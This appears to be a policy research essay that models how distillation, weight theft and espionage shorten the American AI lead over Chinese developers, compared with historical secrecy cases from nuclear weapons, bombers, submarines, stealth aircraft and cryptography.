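A simple model can turn these ideas into months. Its inputs are illustrative, chosen to produce a lead close to the measured ones. One month of progress means what the leader achieves in a month at full speed. Then:

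monthly change in the lead = v − s − k × L

- L is the lead, in months of progress.
- v is the leader's speed, which is 1 at full speed.
- s is the follower's homegrown speed.
- k is the strength of leakage, or how much progress the follower gains from leaks each month for every month it is behind.

Leakage depends on L because a follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, while one that has drawn level has nothing.

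If v = 1, s = 0.7 and k = 0.05, a follower six months behind gains 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months of progress from leaks each month. Together with the 0.7 it makes on its own, that matches the leader's speed, so the lead stays at six months. A follower 10 months behind would gain 0.5 from leaks, move at a speed of 1.2 and start to catch up. One only two months behind would move at 0.8 and fall back. In both cases the lead eventually settles at (v − s) ÷ k, which is six months.

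If the leader now ends all leakage, the follower's speed drops to 0.7 and the lead grows by 0.3 months every month, reaching 9.6 months after a year. If the leader only halves the leakage, the lead grows slowly towards a new settled value of 12 months. It is about 7.6 months after one year and 8.7 after two, and takes 28 months to get halfway.

Protection therefore adds months slowly, and there is an upper limit:

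largest possible gain = derived share of the follower's speed × months elapsed

With a derived share of 30 percent, a year of perfect protection adds at most 3.6 months to the lead. At scaling01's rate, the length of software task a model can handle doubles about every four months, so 3.6 months is a little less than one doubling. A leader that starts six to nine months ahead would need 10 to 20 months without leaks to reach a one-year lead, and 50 to 60 months to reach a two-year lead.

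The safety margin grows faster than this. L measures how far the follower is behind on the leader's path, as testers do when they count back to the date of an older model. But a follower without leaks covers that distance at a speed of only 0.7. On the day leakage ends, it needs 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 months to reach the leader's current model, up from six. After a year, it needs 9.6 ÷ 0.7, or almost 14 months. If the leader only halves the leakage, the follower needs about 8.4 months after a year. Most of the improvement therefore depends on stopping nearly all the leaks and keeping them stopped while the follower catches up.

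Even perfect security would not reduce k to zero, because k also includes leakage through papers and product launches, which help a follower more when it is further behind. If they account for 0.02 of the 0.05, perfect security leaves k at 0.02, and the lead after a year is 7.9 months instead of the 9.6 months it would be with k at zero.

### How the result changes with the inputs

The evidence suggests that distillation supplies 10 to 20 percent of the follower's progress, or as much as 45 percent if Chhabra is right. Methods that leak in other ways add to this. A derived share of 10 to 50 percent covers most of the disagreement and implies a homegrown speed between 0.5 and 0.9.

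The measured lag limits k. Most of the 2026 estimates are between four and eight months, and Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven, so s and k together should give a settled lead in that range. For example, s = 0.5 with k = 0.025 would give a lead of 20 months, which no tester has found. The table shows combinations that fit, with leads in months.

| Homegrown speed (s) | Leakage (k) | Settled lead | After 1 year, leakage halved | After 1 year, no leakage | After 2 years, no leakage |
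|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 17.0 |

Ending all leakage would add 1.2 to 6 months to the lead in the first year, while halving it would add about half a month to a little over two months. Halving is the more realistic goal because distillers quickly replace banned accounts and methods can leak from a company in many ways.

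If the lead has already settled, the months gained in a year by ending all leakage depend only on s. Both combinations with s = 0.8 gain 2.4 months, although one starts with twice the lead. To estimate what security is worth, one therefore needs to know how fast the follower would move alone, which can't be inferred from today's lag. For example, a follower with s = 0.9 and k = 0.017 and one with s = 0.5 and k = 0.083 would both stay about six months behind.

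The difference would appear only after the leaks stopped, and would be hard to detect even then. With a derived share of 15 percent, the lag would grow by 0.9 months in half a year. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by more than that in the six weeks after its launch, only because Moonshot had released nothing newer. Testers would probably have to follow several generations of models to tell whether a crackdown on distillation had worked.

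### What the model leaves out

The model treats leakage as a steady flow, but the theft of a weights file could remove the whole lead at once. A developer with a 9.6-month lead would then need 32 months without leaks to regain it.

It also assumes that protection works from the first day. In *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, Dean (2025) estimated that a top-priority effort with government help would take about 12 months to raise weight security from SL3 to SL5. Suppose a developer begins such an effort two years before it expects to build a dangerous model, and leakage stops only when the work is finished. With s = 0.7, it gains 3.6 months by the time the model is ready, half of what it would have gained with full protection from the start.

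Methods take longer to protect in Dean's forecast. Even after the leading company cuts the number of employees who know its latest methods from about 2,000 to 200, he thinks at least one of them is likely to be a spy or acting under coercion. The company doesn't fully protect its methods until 2028. It tightens weight security to SL4 only after China has stolen its best model, when it has much less of a lead left to protect.

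The leader's margin depends on its nearest follower. By Raschka's count on 3 December, Moonshot was three months behind and Amazon six. If protection added 0.3 months to Moonshot's lag every month and did not affect Amazon's, Amazon would become the nearest open-weight follower after 10 months. After that, slowing Moonshot further would not lengthen the lead over open-weight models. Measures aimed at China would also leave the much smaller gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google unchanged.

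A follower that lost its leaks would probably respond, for instance by paying Chinese experts to write training data, an option *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* raises. If that raised homegrown speed from 0.7 to 0.8 after six months, the leader would gain 3.0 months in the first year and 2.4 in the second, instead of 3.6 in each. But losing access to American models could also slow the follower at first. CNAS points out that distillation saves Chinese developers compute, because American companies' chips generate the data. Without it, they would have to use some of their own chips to generate data, leaving fewer for experiments.

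The largest omission is AI that does AI research. Suppose such AI raised the leader's speed to 1.5 while the follower's homegrown speed stayed at 0.7 and leakage continued at k = 0.05. After a year, the lead would be 10.5 months of progress at the old pace, larger than if the leader had ended all leakage at today's speeds. But if AI also raised the follower's homegrown speed by half, the lead would settle at nine months of progress at the old pace. The follower would still be six calendar months behind, as before, but the capability gap would be 50% larger.

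Which of these happens depends partly on leakage. A follower that steals or rents the leader's automated researcher can speed up its own work, so a leak would raise s permanently rather than supply a single method. Protection therefore becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI wrote in April that the gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected this to change within a few years, possibly widening the gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with little.

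How soon that will happen is uncertain. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain of Epoch*, Lambert (2026) asked Denain about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Denain did not think OpenAI's and Anthropic's published measurements were strong evidence that progress would soon accelerate by itself. He was more impressed that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding tool, was doubling every month, though he thought some of that growth might reflect a switch from ChatGPT. Two months later, Tilmanr and Schaeffer thought recent updates pointed to shorter timelines.

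### Published estimates

Several people have estimated how much leakage shortens the American lead, or how long the lead could become without it. *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* takes the most pessimistic view of security. It argues that if transformative AI arrives soon, American companies will still have inadequate security, and China will probably steal their models and methods. The two countries would then be roughly equal, however good China's own industry was. Likewise, if a Chinese company led and kept its models closed, the United States would steal from it.

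| Source | Estimate | Basis | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra, July 2026 | Distillation shortened the lead by about six to nine months | Judgment | Chinese companies could not have replaced what they took |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | A lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 is possible | Judgment | Governments close loopholes in chip controls as well as curbing distillation |
| Ahmed, 2026 | Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind | Forecast | Chip shortages and the crackdown on distillation both slow China |
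| America First Policy Institute | The lead could be far larger than seven months without distillation | Judgment from the timing of releases | Distillation causes the steady lag |
| Dean, April 2025 | One theft removes much of a six-month lead | Scenario, partly informed by polls of security professionals | China steals the newest model in early 2027 |
| *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* | Theft removes almost the whole lead | Judgment | Powerful AI arrives before good security |
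| Buck | A company's private knowledge is worth about 2.5 months | Judgment | The person who gains it is a safety researcher |
| RAND, July 2026 | Leaked methods could save an adversary years | Judgment, supported by a calculated rate of progress | The adversary would not soon find the methods itself |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Two to four years of secret methods are worth 10 to 100 times more compute | Calculated from an assumed rate of progress | Followers find few of the methods themselves |
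| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller | Weak guess, based partly on tests of small models | The results carry over to frontier models |

The estimates in months are judgments, forecasts or scenarios. The calculated figures describe compute, and converting them into months requires more assumptions.

As noted in the discussion of research methods, more compute and better methods together gave the leader about a 15-fold gain a year. At that rate, Epoch AI's guess translates to almost five months of the leader's progress for a threefold saving in compute and about seven for a fivefold saving. That range is close to Chhabra's figure and well above the two to four months that a distillation share of 10 to 20 percent implies.

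But there are good reasons to expect less. Epoch AI found that the savings varied enormously between tests. One of its examples, the American model Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several techniques its developers used. The small models in these tests also had more to gain from distilling a strong model than Kimi K3 would. And losing the savings would set the follower back only once. If distillation cuts the cost of training to a third, losing it would delay the follower by about five months, after which the lead would stop growing.

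Anthropic's range is the most ambitious, and the model gives a rough check on it. The start of 2028 is 13 months after December 2026. If China is six months behind now and stops making progress, it will be 19 months behind by then. A 24-month lead is therefore impossible if Anthropic means the lag that testers measure. Even a 12-month lag would require 46 percent of China's progress to come from the United States, and every source of that 46 percent to be cut off immediately.

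Anthropic probably uses "lead" to mean the time China would need to catch up, because in its favourable scenario China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. A 12-month lead in this sense requires a derived share of 24 percent, and a 24-month lead requires 49 percent. A share of 24 percent is plausible if it includes smuggled chips and foreign data centres as well as distillation. However, American AI companies cannot close those sources of compute themselves, and the calculation assumes that all of them close on the first day.

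## Atomic and hydrogen bomb secrets after 1945

No one has stopped the leaks from American AI companies and measured the effect on their lead, but the atomic bomb provides a historical comparison. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested a copy on 29 August 1949, after its spies had collected perhaps 10,000 pages of documents. The American lead lasted a little over four years despite this very large leak. Historians and the Soviet designers have estimated how long it would have lasted without the leak.

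### How long Americans expected the lead to last

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950 to 1953 |
| May 1948 | Physicist Arthur Compton | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
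| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 |

Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, notes that people with more secret information tended to expect the Soviet bomb to take longer. Groves, who had run the wartime programme that built the American bomb, knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which most other forecasters did not know. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, whereas many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. Groves correctly predicted what would slow the Soviets down, including the shortage of uranium and the state of their industry, but he didn't foresee how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome these obstacles.

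The CIA made a similar mistake. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) describes reports from a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The calcium was for extracting uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to produce 60 tons of it. Analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets didn't have that much uranium.

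In July 1948, the CIA thought the US atomic monopoly would most likely last five more years, until 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 14 months later. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before that test and, according to the National Security Archive, again three weeks after it, just before President Truman announced that the monopoly was over.

Gordin compares these forecasts with today's predictions of artificial general intelligence. Companies rather than armies now keep the secrets, and forecasters still often fail to define what they are predicting. In the 1940s, "five years" could mean the time until a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people kept repeating the same figure as the years passed.

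### What the stolen designs saved

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to obtain, because a reactor can make it from ordinary uranium, but a plutonium bomb is harder to design. A uranium-235 bomb can fire one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium would start reacting too early for that to work, so the designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once, a method called *implosion*. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb.

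Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, told Higgins that the stolen plans brought the test forward by two or three years (*Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*). The historian David Holloway similarly estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives one to two years as a common estimate. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin leaves open whether spying saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists had to check so much of what they received.

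All of these are judgements. Khariton's carries some extra weight because he had a reason to play down the spies. In Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, he rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, and not Soviet physicists, deserved the credit for the bomb. The estimates can be turned into a share of the work:

share of the work replaced by spying = years saved ÷ years needed without spying

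The share of time saved by spying is 20 percent if it saved one year out of five, and 43 percent if it saved three years out of seven.

Two later events suggest that the true saving was about two years. In 1951 the Soviets first produced highly enriched uranium, which would have let them build the simpler kind of bomb. That year they also tested an implosion bomb of their own design, which Khariton said was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. But his team had put its own design aside to copy the American bomb, and might have finished it sooner without the stolen plans.

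### Uranium, industry and proof that a bomb could work

The Soviet project needed more than the American plans to build a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, first promised a bomb for 1947. Although he had the American design, he missed that date by two years, partly because of trouble producing plutonium.

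The Soviet government was particularly worried about uranium, and in August 1945 it didn't know where it would get enough. Khariton and a colleague had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If the bomb also came a year sooner as a result, this one lucky find saved about half as much time as all the spying. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in their zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them in mining and prospecting.

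The Soviets also benefited from learning that a bomb was possible, which better security at Los Alamos could not have hidden once the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Soviet spies had sent Moscow a British report in 1941 explaining how to build a bomb, but the leadership did nothing with it at first. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Even in May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

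### The Smyth Report

The US government itself published a good deal about the bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report covered uranium separation, reactor construction and plutonium production, but left out implosion and some other technical details.

Groves approved the report because he expected thousands of scientists to leave the project and talk. A published account made clear what they could discuss and what they could be imprisoned for revealing. Officials also thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets would soon learn most of its contents anyway.

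Ord thinks the Smyth Report was of little use to the Soviets except as confirmation, since spies had already told them much of what it contained. Gordin thinks it helped more, as a general guide for the many engineers who joined the project. Gordin's view seems more likely, because very few people were allowed to see the stolen documents. Kurchatov had to pass off some of their contents as his own intuition, but he could give the Smyth Report to anyone.

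The government drew attention to one secret by trying to remove it from the report. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The government deleted the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the problem must be important.

Based on the Soviet spies' success, Ord expects that even if an AI developer had the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. A company that left safety until just before it finished building powerful AI would then have almost no lead to use, so he wants safety research to proceed alongside the rest. That is sensible advice, but the history of the bomb doesn't show that leaked ideas always end a lead so quickly. The Soviets had a detailed account of implosion by October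 1945 and still needed almost four years to build a bomb, because they had to find uranium and build reactors. A rival that already had the equivalent of those reactors would have caught up much sooner.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. It can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The American physicist Edward Teller spent years on a design called the Classical Super, in which an atomic bomb would ignite one end of a long tube of deuterium, but the design didn't seem to work. In spring 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better method, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel.

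The United States tested this two-stage design in November 1952. The device released the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT, but it weighed about 80 tons and no aircraft could have dropped it. In August 1953 the Soviets tested their first hydrogen bomb, Andrei Sakharov's Sloika, or "layer cake", which surrounded an atomic core with layers of uranium and fusion fuel. It fit in an aircraft and had a yield of 400,000 tons, about a fifth of it from fusion. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a two-stage bomb with a yield of 1.6 million tons.

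The American lead was nine months if the Sloika counts as a hydrogen bomb, as Khariton believed, and three years if only two-stage designs count. According to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), American experts had political reasons to care whether the Sloika counted. An early Soviet success would have supported Teller's complaint that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, and others had held back the American programme.

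Experts also disagreed about what Fuchs had given away. He lost contact with the American work in 1946, five years before the breakthrough. Bethe argued that anything Fuchs knew was useless or even misleading. Teller replied that Fuchs had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on an early way of using radiation to compress the fuel.

Soviet records support parts of both arguments. Goncharov reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that in March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the Classical Super that included radiation compression. Soviet leaders took it as a sign of American progress and within three months ordered an official hydrogen bomb programme. But they didn't show the description to Sakharov's group, and he thought of the Sloika that autumn without it. In April 1949 the group did receive stolen measurements of how readily two forms of hydrogen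 fuse, but an American journal had published similar figures 12 days earlier.

The two-stage design is harder to trace. Yakov Zeldovich, a Soviet physicist with access to Fuchs's documents, later helped develop it, so he may have remembered something useful. But the Soviet breakthrough came about six years after the documents arrived. Wellerstein and Geist think the Sloika was crucial to the breakthrough, and the first Soviet sketch of a two-stage weapon shows an atomic bomb in a box with a Sloika.

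Other explanations have weaker support. The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reported that experts thought the Soviets might have worked out the design from the fallout of American tests. Holloway says the Soviets collected fallout in 1954 and could tell that the Americans had used fusion, but did not deduce the design from it. He also cites a November 1955 letter in which the Soviet project's leaders said they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea. The History News Network reports that the book *The Nuclear Express* blames an unnamed spy at Los Alamos, and that historians call its case sketchy but worth investigating.

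The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted three years at most, even though the two-stage design probably stayed secret. The atomic bomb lead had lasted four years despite leaks of the design. By the 1950s, the Soviet Union had its own uranium, reactors and experienced weapons designers, so it needed less help.

### What a copier still has to learn

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that documents never contain everything a weapons designer needs. Some of the knowledge, such as a feel for whether a small change will ruin a design, is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and can't fully write it down. Anyone copying a weapon therefore has to repeat much of the original work. Khariton's account supports this. His team had sketches of the American bomb without all the calculations, and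 redid the calculations partly to check that the plans were not a trick.

Britain fits the theory less well. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so they brought home experience as well as documents. Yet Britain, which began its bomb programme in 1947, did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviets. Limited money and the time needed to build reactors probably explain more of that delay than missing skills.

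Britain had to work alone after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear information under strict government control and ended the wartime partnership. The United States lost a useful partner, since British scientists had shown in 1941 that a bomb was practical and had corrected a basic mistake in the American approach. The Act did keep later American work from Fuchs, who had returned to Britain, but he had already passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and full cooperation resumed the next year.

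Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs, experience from the job, and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan still needed about a decade to produce enough material for a bomb, and first tested one in 1998. The theft probably saved Pakistan years, but Ord points out that small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States had made centrifuges work after the war with fairly minor improvements to existing techniques. Another country could therefore have developed them without stealing the designs.

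### What the United States did with its lead

The United States made one serious attempt to use its monopoly to prevent an arms race. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed.

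Holloway found no substantive discussion between the two governments in the ten months from Hiroshima to the start of those talks. He thinks Truman should have told Stalin about the bomb before using it, which might have reduced the mistrust. But he also thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, so a longer monopoly might not have produced an agreement. Meanwhile, the United States enlarged its stockpile and tested improved designs instead of using its lead to slow its weapons work.

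The Soviet test in 1949 forced a decision about the hydrogen bomb. In October, the government's main scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against building it and hoped that American restraint would set an example. Their report was secret, as was the evidence that the Classical Super design might not work, so most of Congress and the public could not judge the danger or the chance of success. The dispute reached the newspapers only late in the year, and Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead in January 1950.

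In April 1950 *Scientific American* printed an article by Bethe criticising the decision. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, made the magazine remove technical passages and had 3,000 copies burned, although Bethe said the information was already public.

Truman had announced his hydrogen bomb decision publicly, so the Soviets did not need a spy to learn of it. Their scientists had recommended building one the previous summer, but Beria had been busy with the atomic test and had not acted. After the announcement he asked for plans at once, and Stalin approved them before the end of February.

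## Secrecy in aircraft, submarines and codes after 1945

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, but some other military leads have lasted for decades. Drawing lessons for AI from them requires knowing how long each lead lasted, what ended it, and whether secrecy or something else sustained it.

### The B-29 bomber and the Nene engine

The Soviet Union copied both the atomic bomb and the bomber that dropped it. The United States spent about $3 billion developing and building the B-29, more than it spent on the Manhattan Project, and ignored a Soviet request for 120 of them. Then, starting in July 1944, four B-29s came down in the Soviet Far East, three of them in good enough condition to fly again. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft within two years.

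Tupolev's team took one bomber apart and measured, weighed and photographed every piece, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Soviet mills couldn't roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so engineers had to decide for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would work. Hundreds of factories learned to make new plastics, electronics and instruments. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order.

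The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, so the lead lasted less than five years. It ended because the Soviet Union, which already had an aircraft industry, obtained a complete aircraft to copy. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and had a suitable engine of their own. By 1947 the United States was already testing the B-36, a larger bomber that would soon replace the B-29. But Tupolev's copy, the Tu-4, was good enough to drop an atomic bomb, which it did in a test in October 1951. The leader's newer technology may not matter to a follower that needs only a particular capability.

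Britain gave up its lead in jet engines voluntarily. In 1946 the government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union its Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Soviet engineers, who had been relying on copies of weaker German engines, fitted a Nene to the prototype of the MiG-15 fighter, which flew in December 1947. In 1948 they were producing their own copy of the engine, about four years after Rolls-Royce first ran the original. The MiG-15 appeared over Korea in November 1950 and outclassed every Western fighter there until the United States sent its newest, the F-86.

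The sale probably saved the Soviet Union some years, though its engineers were working on their own jet engines. It shows how much a capable buyer can learn from a product, even without drawings.

### Quiet submarines

A submarine hides by being quiet, because other ships find it mainly by listening. American engineers began making nuclear submarines much quieter in the early 1960s, partly by mounting noisy machinery on platforms that kept vibrations away from the hull. Soviet submarines stayed loud enough for the US Navy to follow them, often without the Soviet crews knowing. The American lead in quieting lasted until the mid-1980s, when the Soviet Navy received its first Akula-class submarine, which was far quieter than earlier Soviet submarines.

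Spying was one way the Soviet Union learned American secrets about codes and submarines. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold it secrets from 1967 until his arrest in 1985, and recruited relatives and a friend to help. He supplied settings for the Navy's cipher machines, which let Soviet intelligence read Navy messages and learn how easily the Americans could track Soviet submarines. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, report that the ring also helped the Soviets learn how the Americans made quiet propellers.

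Soviet factories could not use that last piece of information because their milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut the precisely shaped blades a quiet propeller needs. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviets suitable machines, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the group through which Western countries and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba's subsidiary had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model.

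When the sale became public in 1987, many American politicians blamed it for the quieter submarines. The sale can't fully explain them, because Soviet submarines had begun to improve in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Walker's information had probably given the Soviet Navy a reason to prioritize quietness, and much of the remaining improvement came from Soviet engineers' own work. It is still hard to say how much each of these contributed.

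The American lead, however, lasted more than ten years after Walker began spying, even though his leak was very serious. Secrecy had kept the Soviets from realising how badly their submarines' noise exposed them. Once they knew, they still had to build quieter machinery and obtain the tools they needed.

### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft is hard to see on radar because its shape deflects radar waves away from the receiver and its surface absorbs some of them. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist in Moscow, published a paper on how to calculate the way waves scatter from edges. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft laboratory, the Skunk Works, admitted in his memoirs that this paper gave the Americans the idea, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*.

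The Soviet military had the theory first but didn't use it because, according to War on the Rocks, the generals weren't interested when Ufimtsev and his institute tried to apply it to aircraft. In the United States, the aircraft company Northrop developed the theory in unclassified work, and the Air Force passed the results to Northrop's competitor Lockheed. The government imposed tight secrecy only in 1977, when the work had moved on to actual aircraft.

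The United States had a 29-year lead in stealth aircraft. Lockheed's F-117, the first operational one, flew in 1981. Russia's first stealth fighter, the Su-57, flew in 2010 and China's J-20 flew in 2011, according to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Secrecy can explain only the early part of the American lead in stealth aircraft. The United States admitted in 1988 that the F-117 existed and used it in the televised war against Iraq in 1991. In 1999 Serbian forces shot one down, and Russian and Chinese specialists examined the wreck. Russia and China had therefore known for about 20 years that stealth worked, and had had wreckage to study for more than ten, before either flew a stealth aircraft of its own. The United States also benefited from the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991, after which Russia had little money for new fighters. The lead might have been shorter against a rival that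 could afford to compete.

### Why stolen designs were not enough

Gilli and Gilli think the main reason is that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. They compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany built equal or better ships within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early reports of the British design and held back research on turbines.

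China had much more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China also recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies, and bought foreign engines to take apart. Yet its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, 12 years after the F-22. It was easier to detect than the F-22, and its intended engines weren't ready, even though China had spent about $22 billion developing military jet engines between 2010 and 2015. One of the intended engines had exploded in a ground test in 2015.

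The first of Gilli and Gilli's two explanations is that a copier needs *absorptive capacity*, the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and trained workers required to use what it has stolen. In 1910 a country could get much of this from its civilian factories, since a car maker could quickly learn to build aircraft engines. Today few civilian factories work to the precision that a stealth fighter requires, where three slightly loose screws can make the plane visible to radar.

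Know-how is also now divided among many people in large organisations. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a spy or defector from that project could reveal only a small part of it. Much of what those engineers know is tacit, like the skills of bomb designers, and even the organisation that developed it can lose it. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads.

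Their evidence is strong on how little China had achieved by 2018, but weaker on how much the thefts had helped. They point out that the J-20 took about 20 years from the start of the project to enter service, as long as the F-22. But China began with experience of building Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so without foreign help it might have taken 30 years, in which case the help saved ten years. They also underestimate the money saved. They put the cost of a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and that of an F-22 at $143 million, which is a saving of 16 to 30 percent, rather than the 14 to 20 percent they report.

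Robert Farley, an American scholar of military technology, replied that China may have been behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. In their answer, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis argued that having the second-best stealth may be worth little against good detection, because a small flaw can reveal an aircraft. Their argument holds for a fight against the world's best air force, but the second-best aircraft might still defeat Taiwan's or Japan's.

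Events since then have partly supported Farley. Complexity delayed China for a long time but did not stop it. In RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* (January 2026), Justin Bronk calls the current J-20A technologically mature. China was building about 20 J-20s a year in 2020 and about 120 a year by late 2025. By then it also had long-range air-to-air missiles that outranged American ones. IISS's *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment* (2024) described the J-20 as almost certainly easier to detect than the F-22, but found the overall gap in combat aircraft far narrower than 20 years earlier.

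A country can copy an aircraft and still lack the know-how to use it well. A US Air Force analysis, reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), found that Chinese experts credit American success to advanced technology, whereas the Air Force credits combining stealth with the rest of its operations.

### Two discoveries in code-making

Cryptography resembles AI research more than aircraft development does, because a discovery can be a few pages of mathematics that a rival can use without a factory. Two cryptographic discoveries of the 1970s had very different histories.

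Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spy agency, realised that this might not be necessary. In what is now called *public-key cryptography*, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a different key that unlocks it. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

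GCHQ kept the secret from the public for 27 years, until 1997, but its lead was much shorter. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT matched Cocks's method in 1977. Outsiders therefore took six years to match the idea and between two and four to match the methods, without the help of a leak. GCHQ made little use of its head start, partly because the computers of the time were too slow, and American companies later built an industry on the published version.

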